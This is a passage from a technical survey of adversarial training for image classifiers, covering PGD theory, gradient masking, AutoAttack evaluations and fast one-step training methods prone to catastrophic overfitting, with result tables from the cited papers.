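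With this loss, they proved that PGD finds a nearly optimal attack whenever some allowed change flips the label by a wide enough margin. If each attack has Euclidean length at most ν and a linear classifier can separate the classes with margin m > ν, training makes the probability of such a flip as small as desired. The bound on the number of training steps grows with 1/(m − ν)². For m = 1, this factor is 25 times as large at ν = 0.9 as at ν = 0.5.

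The restrictions are severe. Photographs of cats and dogs aren't linearly separable by a wide margin, and Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that data that are separable in this way don't require a neural network. The proof also doesn't cover attacks that flip the label only narrowly, except when α = 1 and the network is linear. It fails for ordinary ReLUs, where α = 0.

Two-layer ReLU networks also permit an exact convex reformulation, at a steep price. Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen showed in 2020 that ordinary training of such a network is equivalent to a convex problem, provided that it has enough hidden units and a penalty on large weights. Each hidden unit has an on-off pattern, the list of training examples on which it is active, and for a given pattern its output is linear in its weights. The convex problem assigns separate weights to every possible pattern and uses linear constraints to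 keep them consistent with it. For n examples in r dimensions, the number of patterns can reach

$$2\left[\binom{n-1}{0}+\binom{n-1}{1}+\dots+\binom{n-1}{r-1}\right]$$

Ten examples in two dimensions allow 20 patterns, and a thousand examples in ten dimensions allow about 5 × 10²¹.

An attacker complicates the reformulation, because perturbing the input can switch units on or off. One can require every unit to keep its state throughout the box around each training example. The score is then linear in δ within each box, so the inner maximisation has the same closed-form solution as for a linear classifier, and the problem stays convex. But this requirement may exclude the best network, whose units might switch inside a box.

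### A linear classifier that never settles

Even with an exact attack and a convex φ, training can fail if the defender retrains to the optimum after each attack. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear classifier trained by alternating best responses. The attacker finds the worst change to the data for the current weights, the defender finds the optimal weights for the altered data, and these steps repeat. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on the weights.

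In one example, a single feature equals 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other, with ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.001. If the weight w is positive, the attacker shifts the feature by 0.02 towards the wrong class, which reverses its sign, and the best new weight is −10. If w is negative, the attacker shifts the feature by 0.02 the other way, to 0.03 for the first class, and the best new weight is 30. The weights then alternate between −10 and 30 forever, with worst-case losses of 1.35 and 1.75. Setting w = 0, which ignores the feature, would give a loss of 1.

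Balcan and colleagues proved that, in general, the weight on any feature whose mean is smaller than ε either switches sign or is zero after each round. If there are enough such features and λ is large enough, training never converges. The game still has a Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives these features no weight. In the example, the attacker's equilibrium strategy is to shift the feature by only 0.01, which makes it useless. A full shift of 0.02 would make it informative again, with the opposite sign.

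In a simulation with 2,000 weak features and one robust feature that agreed with the label 70% of the time, the alternating method reached 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. Minimising φ directly, using the closed form for the attack, gave 70% accuracy on both.

The gap between the two methods depends on how long the defender trains against each attack. Balcan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish zeros from ones on MNIST with ε = 64/255. With five gradient steps per attack, the alternating method had about 20% robust accuracy after ten rounds, compared with about 80% for direct minimisation. With one step per attack, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. Adding a second step lowered the alternating method's robust accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20 points.

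A single step at the exact worst case is a subgradient step on φ, which is convex for a linear classifier. In the one-feature example, steps of size 1 bring w from 30 to within 0.03 of zero in about 1,400 updates and keep it there. Further steps against the same attack lower the loss on input changes the attacker would no longer choose. The standard training loop avoids this by computing a new attack on each batch before every update.

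## Measurements of the loss surface

For some ReLU networks, finding the input change that most increases the loss is NP-hard, but training may never produce such networks. Researchers have therefore tested trained networks to see how close gradient steps on the input come to the largest loss, and how the worst-case loss varies with the parameters.

### A hundred thousand restarts

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues took five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks.

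The final losses for each image and network fell in a narrow range without outliers, which suggests that the local maxima have similar heights. The losses were also much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

The runs' end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Unrelated directions in so many dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular. For two random corners of the MNIST box, the angle typically differs from 90 degrees by only about 2 degrees. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So PGD was finding many separate peaks of similar height.

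Huang et al. and Shaham et al. had linearised the inner maximisation because they considered it too hard to solve. The restart experiment suggested that an attack doesn't need the global maximum, since almost any local maximum gives nearly the same loss. Mądry et al. compared this to the common belief that ordinary training works because most local minima are about equally good. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find local maxima with much higher loss than PGD does. But local maxima with similar loss don't necessarily give similar gradients with respect to θ, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the loss value that PGD returns than for the direction of the update.

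Mądry and colleagues also acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. If PGD reaches such a peak only from a fraction p of the box, the chance that all 100,000 starts miss it is (1 − p)^100,000, which is still about 5% for p = 0.00003. Many regions fill a far smaller fraction of the box. For example, a region that spans 95% of the allowed range in each of the 784 pixels fills only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the MNIST box.

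The losses from different PGD runs can also cluster far below the maximum. On the earlier network that encodes a 3-SAT formula, nearly all of 100,000 runs would satisfy between about 830 and 920 of 1,000 clauses, even though the maximum could be 1,000. The runs' end points would be almost perpendicular, as on MNIST.

Restarts also lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network in their MNIST tests, from 93.2% under one 40-step run per image to 90.4% under 20 such runs. Accuracy was 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. Small differences in loss can determine whether an image near the decision boundary is misclassified.

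### Exact answers on small networks

On a small network, a solver can find the true worst case, against which an attack can be measured. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used formal verification to find the smallest input change that fools a small MNIST network. Carlini and Wagner's iterative gradient attack came within 12% of that optimum.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) represents the on-off state of each ReLU as an integer variable, which lets a solver rule out many on-off patterns at once. For two networks, the solver either found an adversarial example or proved that none exists for each test image at every ε tested. It also found more errors than PGD on every network in the comparison.

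PGD can miss adversarial examples on only a small share of inputs. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), PGD with ε = 0.1 fooled one small network on 12% of inputs and another on 10%. Robustness certificates covered all but 12% of inputs for each network, so PGD missed adversarial examples on at most about 2% of inputs.

These results are compatible with the hardness proofs, which don't rule out exact answers on a small network trained to classify digits. Exact solvers are too slow for large networks, so people check an attack by running a stronger one.

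### Gradient masking

An attack may fail because the network is robust or because its gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, all meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradient masking that resulted from their design. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

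| Cause of masking | Effect on the gradient | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| A step without a useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values | Zero, missing or wrong | Compute the step as usual, but backpropagate through a smooth approximation of it |
| Random changes to the input or the network | Depends on a single random draw | Average the gradient over many draws |
| A long optimisation loop before classification | Vanishes or explodes | Change variables so that the attack can bypass the loop |

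Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of masking. It is likely if one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, if attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. It is also likely if raising ε doesn't make attacks more successful, or if an attack with no limit on ε still fails on some images. PGD training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, and its CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy under attack. One-step training is less reliable, because catastrophic overfitting can produce a network that only appears to resist the attack.

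These signs can't prove that masking is absent. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticised treating them as a sufficient test. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) automated six checks and found a simple bug in the four most widely used Python attack libraries, whose PGD returned the last point of a run even if an earlier point had fooled the network. They also described attacks that get stuck on flat parts of the surface. They warn that even if an attack passes all six checks, a stronger one may succeed.

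### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each new defence. An image counts as robust only if all four fail:

- **APGD on the cross-entropy** is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. It starts with steps of size 2ε to explore the box. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. It then continues from the best point so far.
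- **APGD on the difference of logits ratio (DLR)** runs the same search on another loss, once for each of nine wrong classes.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. The table compares two networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD and two from other defences, by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) and Pang and colleagues (2020).

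| Network | Published robust accuracy | APGD on cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| PGD training, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 79.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.5% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

The result of the restart experiment is well supported for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. After APGD was run on the cross-entropy loss, the other three attacks lowered accuracy by only another 0.7 points.

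It holds up less well on MNIST, where a random search beat every gradient attack. This is a warning sign of gradient masking, and it shows that the gradient attacks missed some harmful perturbations. The gap widens as ε grows. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) trained MNIST networks with ε = 0.4 and measured a test error of 8.6% under the PGD attack used in training, but 19.6% under Square Attack. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 11% of the images.

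### Why attacks on the cross-entropy stall

The last two rows of the table show that a gradient attack can fail badly on one loss and succeed on another. If zᵢ is the network's score for class i and pᵢ the resulting probability, the input gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is very confident in the correct label y, every coefficient in this formula is close to zero. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so small coefficients would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but computers can round them to zero. With two classes and 32-bit floating-point numbers, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the correct class's score exceeds the other by about 17. Once the lead exceeds about 104, the other probability also rounds to zero, and so does the computed gradient.

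Multiplying all scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein reversed the effect on the network of Atzmon and colleagues by dividing its scores by a constant, after which PGD found many more adversarial examples. Their DLR loss avoids the problem by measuring the lead relative to another difference between scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

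Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. For scores of 60, 20 and 0, with the first class correct, the loss is −40/60, or about −0.67. Dividing all three scores by ten does not change the loss.

Rounding also affects networks not designed as defences. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in networks trained on images from paper ballots. Many of these networks gave their answers with 100% confidence. A modified DLR loss made the attacks work again.

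Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, kept the cross-entropy but rescaled the scores before every attack step to minimise the effect of rounding. On 13 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks they tested at ε = 8/255, 100 steps of PGD on the plain cross-entropy gave robust accuracies 1.2 to 3.4 points above AutoAttack's. On the other two, the gaps were 7.9 and 39 points. With rescaling, PGD came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all but one network. So most of the gap on CIFAR-10 came from the choice of loss, since the same kind of local search could close it. On a PGD-trained MNIST network, rescaling made no difference, and PGD stayed about 2 points above AutoAttack.

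Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller rounding errors. That fits the 39-point gap, but adversarially trained networks rarely give the correct class a lead close to 17. A second explanation is that the change with the highest cross-entropy may not produce a wrong prediction, even when another allowed change does. For example, one allowed change might give three classes the probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, where the first class is correct. The prediction is right and the loss is 0.92. Another might give 0.45, 0.55 and 0, which makes the prediction wrong but the loss only 0.80. An attack that perfectly maximises the cross-entropy would choose the first change, and the image would be wrongly counted as robust.

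To cause an error, the attack has to raise a rival class's score above the correct class's. It can pursue this directly by maximizing the margin loss, which is the rival's score minus the correct class's score. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) points out that this loss is the sum of two cross-entropy objectives, one that lowers the correct class's probability and one that raises the rival's.

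The cross-entropy is still useful early in an attack. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, tested several combinations on a robust CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 70.3% | 272 |
| APGD on DLR | 68.2% | 276 |
| DLR first, then cross-entropy | 69.6% | 274 |
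| Cross-entropy first, then DLR | 67.7% | 276 |
| APGD on DLR, aimed at each rival class in turn | 67.3% | 1,938 |

These gaps matter less for training than for evaluation. Adversarial training minimises the worst-case cross-entropy, so an attack can miss some misclassifications and still reach a loss close to φ. A gap of 2 or 3 points in accuracy therefore doesn't measure how far PGD falls short on the training objective.

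Plain PGD is also still a strong attack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) saves computation by stopping PGD when it starts to cycle. On newer architectures, PGD was often stronger than APGD without further tuning, and most of the ImageNet results were within 1% of published AutoAttack scores.

### The surface in parameter space

A good attack doesn't make the outer minimisation easy. Liu and colleagues studied how the worst-case loss φ changes with θ, and illustrated the problem with a model that has one parameter and one data point, x = 1. Its loss is log(1 + exp(θx)), so a negative θ classifies the point correctly. If the attacker can move x by ε, the worst-case loss is

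$$\varphi(\theta)=\log\!\left(1+\exp(\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|)\right)$$

The attacker moves x up when θ is positive and down when it is negative, which puts a kink in the loss at θ = 0. The slope is (1 − ε)/2 on the left and (1 + ε)/2 on the right, so it jumps by ε. For ε = 0.6, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, and descent can still continue to the left. For ε = 1.2, they are −0.1 and 1.1, so the minimum is at θ = 0, where the model's output does not depend on its input. Liu and colleagues proved that the same happens to any multiclass linear classifier when ε is large enough. For smooth non-linear networks, they bounded the possible jump in the gradient by a quantity proportional to ε.

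They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ε between 0 and 8/255, using PGD to estimate φ. During the first 2,000 updates, a larger ε led to smaller gradients, and the networks took longer to leave their poor starting region. But in the last 2,000 updates, the gradients almost vanished in ordinary training and stayed large in adversarial training, especially for larger ε. Some of this may be noise, since the gradient of a small batch vanishes only if the network fits that batch, which is harder under attack.

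Liu and colleagues examined the kinks more directly by moving the trained parameters a short distance in opposite directions and comparing the attacks on the two resulting networks. The perturbations were almost the same along a random direction but differed a lot along the direction in which the loss curved most, as expected if the sharp curvature comes from the attacker switching to another perturbation. This curvature also increased with ε.

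Their remedy is to start with a weak attacker. In the linear version, ε in training epoch d (one epoch is one pass over the data) is

$$\varepsilon(d)=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,\;\varepsilon_{\text{target}}]}\!\left(\varepsilon_{\min}+(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\,\frac{d}{D}\right)$$

where D is the length of the warm-up. With ε_min at or below zero and ε_max above the target, ε rises from zero to the target and stays there. On MNIST, the warm-up made training work over a wider range of learning rates, and warming up the learning rate instead did not have the same benefit. The table gives test errors for a constant ε and for the linear warm-up, using the strongest of five attacks in each case.

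| Network | Unaltered images, constant ε | Unaltered images, warm-up | Under attack, constant ε | Under attack, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.6% | 1.1% | 19.6% | 17.1% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 28.3% | 23.6% | 58.7% | 58.4% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 18.6% | 18.6% | 57.3% | 55.7% |

The warm-up helped two of the three networks under attack, while the change for VGG was smaller than the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues also tried a periodic version that resets both ε and the learning rate twice and combines the three networks saved along the way. For ResNet18, this lowered the error under attack to 50.7%. With ε held constant, resetting the learning rate and combining three networks already gave 51.0%, so most of the improvement came from the learning rate resets and the combination.

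Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, offer a different explanation for unstable training, in which a few images dominate the updates. They assume that the attack leaves every ReLU in its original on or off state, so the score z is linear in the input. They also ignore the limit ε and analyse an attack that follows the gradient itself instead of its signs. For two classes, such an attack multiplies the length of the loss's input gradient by approximately e^A, where

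$$A=\beta\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_x z\|^2$$

Here p is the predicted probability of the correct class, and β is the step size times the number of steps. If β‖∇ₓz‖² = 10, the factor is about 12 for an image with p = 0.5 but only 1.1 for one with p = 0.99. Images with less certain predictions therefore gain much more influence on the update.

Cheng and colleagues checked a formula derived from this on 16 MNIST networks, and its predictions were off by about 10% on average. In two other networks, the images with the largest A also aligned most closely with the average change the attack made to the update.

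They argue that this makes the parameters oscillate. Gradient descent with step size η along a direction of curvature λ multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so it overshoots whenever ηλ is greater than 1. On MNIST, they found that a weight change of a given size altered the gradient more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, which suggests higher curvature. However, they did not prove that adversarial training raises the largest curvature. According to their analysis, normalising the attack's gradients, as PGD does by taking signs, also reduces the imbalance between images.

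## Training experiments with few inner steps

On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, a gradient attack with enough steps seems to come close to the largest possible loss. Running that many steps usually takes too much compute during training, which needs a new attack on every image at every update. Researchers have therefore trained networks against much weaker attacks and then tested them with strong ones, which shows how well training has to solve the inner maximisation.

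### The price of an attack step

An attack with K steps makes each update take about K + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, timed one pass over CIFAR-10 on a single graphics card. It took 13.1 seconds with one backward pass per update, 25.4 seconds with one extra attack step, and 104.9 seconds with seven. The extra steps made the pass 1.9 and 8.0 times as long, close to the predicted 2 and 8.

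### The 2017 baseline

Mądry and colleagues trained two residual networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, one ten times as wide as the other. The table gives the accuracy of each network on unaltered images and under two attacks.

| Trained on | Network | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | Narrow | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Unaltered images | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
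| FGSM examples | Narrow | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM examples | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples, 7 steps | Narrow | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD examples, 7 steps | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained with FGSM classified images perturbed with FGSM more accurately than unaltered ones, but they misclassified every image perturbed with PGD. FGSM perturbations no longer lowered their accuracy, so the networks were no longer training against an effective attack. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces, to which a network can overfit. FGSM also uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. They found that for smaller ε, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train with.

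With PGD, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily, ending at 1.11 for the narrow network and 0.02 for the wide one. Ordinary training ended with a loss below 0.004 for both. Very small networks trained with PGD predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate. A high final loss therefore doesn't prove that gradient descent got stuck, because the network may be too small.

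Even this baseline solved the inner problem only approximately. The wide network's accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training but 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

### Two gradients from one backward pass

Backpropagation from the loss to the weights nearly reaches the pixels anyway. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used this to get the attack at almost no extra cost. Their method, called Free, works as follows:

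1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation δ.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep the gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
3. Update the weights with the first gradient. Move δ by ε along the signs of the second, and clip it to the box.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the same batch m times, then go to the next batch and start from the δ left over from the last one.

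The method divides the number of passes over the data by m to keep the total number of updates constant. Each step on δ uses a gradient computed before the weight update, so the attack is always one update behind. This is simultaneous descent-ascent, which spirals outwards on θδ, but here it runs for only m rounds before new images arrive.

| Training method, CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | Minutes |
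|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

With each batch repeated eight times in a row (m = 8), Free matched seven-step PGD in about a seventh of the training time. Five runs gave almost the same result. Repeating batches somewhat lowers accuracy on unaltered images, even in training without an attack.

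### Attacking through the first layer only

YOPO, short for "You Only Propagate Once", is a 2019 method by Dinghuai Zhang and others that makes the attack steps cheaper. By the chain rule, the gradient for the pixels is a product of two parts:

$$\nabla_x L = J_1(x+\delta)^{\top} p$$

Here p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output, and J₁ is the matrix of derivatives of that output with respect to the pixels. Computing p takes a pass through the whole network, but J₁ involves only the first layer. YOPO computes p once, holds it fixed for n attack steps through the first layer, then recomputes it.

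The steps would be exact if the layers above the first responded linearly, since p would then not change with δ. If the first layer is a plain convolution, J₁ is also constant, so all n steps go in the same direction and amount to one longer step. YOPO-5-3 takes three such steps after each of five full passes, so it takes fifteen attack steps with little more computation than five full passes. PGD would need sixteen passes for the same number of steps, including one for the update.

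Shafahi and colleagues compared Free with the published result for YOPO-5-3, using the same wide network and batch size. Free reached 48.03% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and YOPO-5-3 reached 47.98%.

### One step from a random start

Wong and colleagues wondered why Free worked when FGSM training didn't, since both take steps of size ε. They suspected that the leftover perturbation helps only because it isn't zero. A random one should then do just as well:

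$$\delta^0\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon),\qquad \delta=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\!\left(\delta^0+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\delta^0,y)\right)$$

A step of size α moves a pixel from a random start to the edge of the box with probability α/(2ε), which is listed in the second column of the next table. All the networks have the same architecture and were tested against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

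| Training method, ε = 8/255 | Pixels at the edge of the box | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero, α = ε | All | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from the last batch's δ, α = ε | – | 42.4% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = ε | 50% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 1.25ε | 62.5% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 2ε | All | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | – | 46.2% | 20.9 |
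| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.7% | 68.8 |

In both runs that ended at zero, every pixel moved by exactly ε. A random start alone is therefore not enough. With α = 2ε, the gradient is still computed at a random point, but the perturbation always ends in a corner of the box. Wong and colleagues concluded that the training examples have to span the whole perturbation set.

They also used an exact solver to check the robustness of small networks trained on MNIST with ε = 0.3. After one-step training, 96.8% of test images stayed correctly classified under every change of up to 0.1 per pixel, compared with 96.7% after training with 40-step PGD. The solver was too slow at ε = 0.3, where accuracy under PGD attack was 88.8% and 89.9%, respectively.

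The main result was a CIFAR-10 network with 45% robust accuracy after six minutes of training, compared with 4,966 minutes for the original PGD code on the same hardware. Most of the speed-up came from changes unrelated to the attack: a learning rate that rises and then falls, lower-precision arithmetic and a different network. These changes cut the training time with seven-step PGD to 17.5 minutes, a 284-fold reduction. Replacing the seven steps with one made training another 2.8 times faster.

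### When the attack stops working

The zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Robustness to PGD collapses within a short stretch of training, even on the training images, while the model still appears robust to the one-step attack. Stopping the run when PGD accuracy fell on a small batch of training images preserved a robust accuracy of 38.9% for the zero start and 40.4% for α = 2ε.

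Two formulas for the loss are enough to show how this can happen. Let t measure the distance from the image along the attack direction, with the edge of the box at t = 1. Early in training, suppose the loss is 0.5 + t. FGSM goes to t = 1 and finds the true maximum of 1.5. Later, suppose the loss is

$$0.2+6t(1-t)$$

The slope at the image is still positive, so FGSM again goes to t = 1, where the training loss has dropped from 1.5 to 0.2. The maximum has moved to t = ½, and the worst-case loss has risen from 1.5 to 1.7. PGD with steps of ¼ would stop at this maximum.

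Training with FGSM lowers the loss only at the point FGSM reaches, and it can do this by curving the loss surface. After that, the images FGSM produces barely raise the loss, and nothing in the training loop undoes the curvature.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found the same kind of curve in a real network. After the network collapsed in training with ε = 8/255, they attacked it with FGSM steps of various sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They use the term "epsilon overfitting" for a network that learns to resist changes of the size used in training but fails on smaller ones.

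### Keeping the surface straight, or adding noise

GradAlign, which Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion proposed in 2020, penalises the curvature directly. It adds to the loss a term that compares the input gradients at the image and at a random point η in the box:

$$\lambda\left[1-\cos\!\left(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y)\right)\right]$$

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, as on a linear surface, and −1 if they point in opposite directions, as on the two sides of the peak in the example. The penalty contains gradients, so differentiating it with respect to θ requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation.

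N-FGSM, which Pau de Jorge and others introduced in 2022, changes only the attack. It draws the starting noise from a range wider than the box, for instance up to 2ε per pixel, takes one signed step and doesn't clip the result. With a step of ε, a pixel can end up anywhere from 0 to 3ε away from its original value, so training can't fit the network to one fixed distance. The method takes no more compute than FGSM. But many of the resulting changes lie outside the perturbation set, so N-FGSM doesn't really approximate the inner maximisation. The network's robustness inside the box comes from training on this broader set of changes.

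In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained over twenty methods with the same code, architecture and schedule. Each run made 100 passes over the data, and the table gives averages over three runs. LIET is a 2025 method that removes information about the label from the training attack. Weight averaging means evaluating a running average of the weights from recent updates.

| Method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, seconds | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
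|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 37.3% | 1,996 | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.1% | 1,902 | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| Free | 44.3% | 1,979 | 21.8% | 13.5% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 1,941 | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 5,612 | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 2,605 | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| PGD | 44.3% | 6,954 | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 7,027 | 26.9% | 19.8% |

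N-FGSM and GradAlign reached similar accuracy, but GradAlign took almost three times as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images, GradAlign took longer than PGD, so there was no reason to use it over PGD.

Starting FGSM from a random point did not reliably prevent collapse. On CIFAR-10, its results had a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs, compared with 0.4 for N-FGSM. Wong and colleagues' successful runs in the earlier table lasted about 30 passes, so they may have ended before a collapse could happen.

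The benchmark favours the one-step methods in two ways. First, it keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, so a run that collapses at the end can still score well. FGSM from zero has 37.3% here rather than 0% for this reason. Second, the benchmark's common set-up includes weight averaging for the one-step methods, and averaging raised the accuracy of PGD on CIFAR-10 by 6.2 points. A comparison with averaged PGD therefore isolates the effect of the attack, and averaged PGD beats N-FGSM on all three data sets.

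### Step sizes that adapt

If fixed step sizes cause the collapse, the attack should shorten its step when the surface starts to curve. Teymourian and colleagues estimate the right length from two slopes. Let g be the input gradient at the starting point, p its signs, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α along p. The slope along p is ‖g‖₁ before the step and p·g′ after it. If the slope changes at a constant rate, it reaches zero, and the loss its peak, at

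$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-\dfrac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}}$$

For the curved loss above, the slope is 6 at the image and −6 after a full step, so α* = 1/(1 + 1) = ½, which is exactly at the peak. If the slope grows over the step instead, the formula no longer gives the location of a peak, and the method takes its largest allowed step.

The gradient g′ is nearly free. The weight update already sends a backward pass through the network from the attacked image, and it only has to continue to the pixels, as in Free. By then it is too late to change the attack on that image, so SORA, the method that gives the paper its name, applies the estimate to the next batch:

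1. Start from random noise in the box and compute the signs p of the input gradient.
2. For each pixel and colour channel, draw a step size at random between 0 and α*. Take the steps without clipping to the box.
3. Update the weights, and record the ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁ from the same backward pass.
4. Fold this ratio into a running average v, and set α* to 0.02/(1 − v), but no higher than 2ε.

With ε = 8/255, the cap of 2ε applies whenever v is above about 0.68, so the method shortens its steps only when the surface curves noticeably.

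The cosine between the same two gradients, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign, also gives an early warning. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, it began to fall at batch 3,775, before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. GradAlign's cosine fell at the same time but takes extra computation. For small steps, 1 − PertAlign grows with the square of the step size and with the curvature that changes the gradient's direction.

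SORA had its largest advantage on PathMNIST, a collection of small medical images with fine textures. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.5%, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM and 0.4% for FGSM. On ImageNet-100, a subset of the ImageNet photos, SORA reached 18.6%, N-FGSM 15.5% and FGSM zero. Each method used the same settings on every data set. The researchers also searched for better settings for several of the competing methods on PathMNIST, but any settings that worked there did much worse on the other data sets.

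On PathMNIST, the full SORA method reached 45.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Accuracy fell to 17.2% without the adaptive step size and to 34.1% with the step size clamped. Removing the random draw for each pixel hardly mattered, leaving accuracy at 45.4%. On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its maximum for nearly the whole run, so SORA was in effect a noise method, much like N-FGSM. Adapting the step seems to matter on data where random noise alone doesn't prevent the collapse.

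### The collapse in weight space

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines how the weights change during the collapse. Pan retrained the benchmark's FGSM method on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights and their running average every 100 batches. All three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% between two consecutive checkpoints, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero. The averaged weights kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout.

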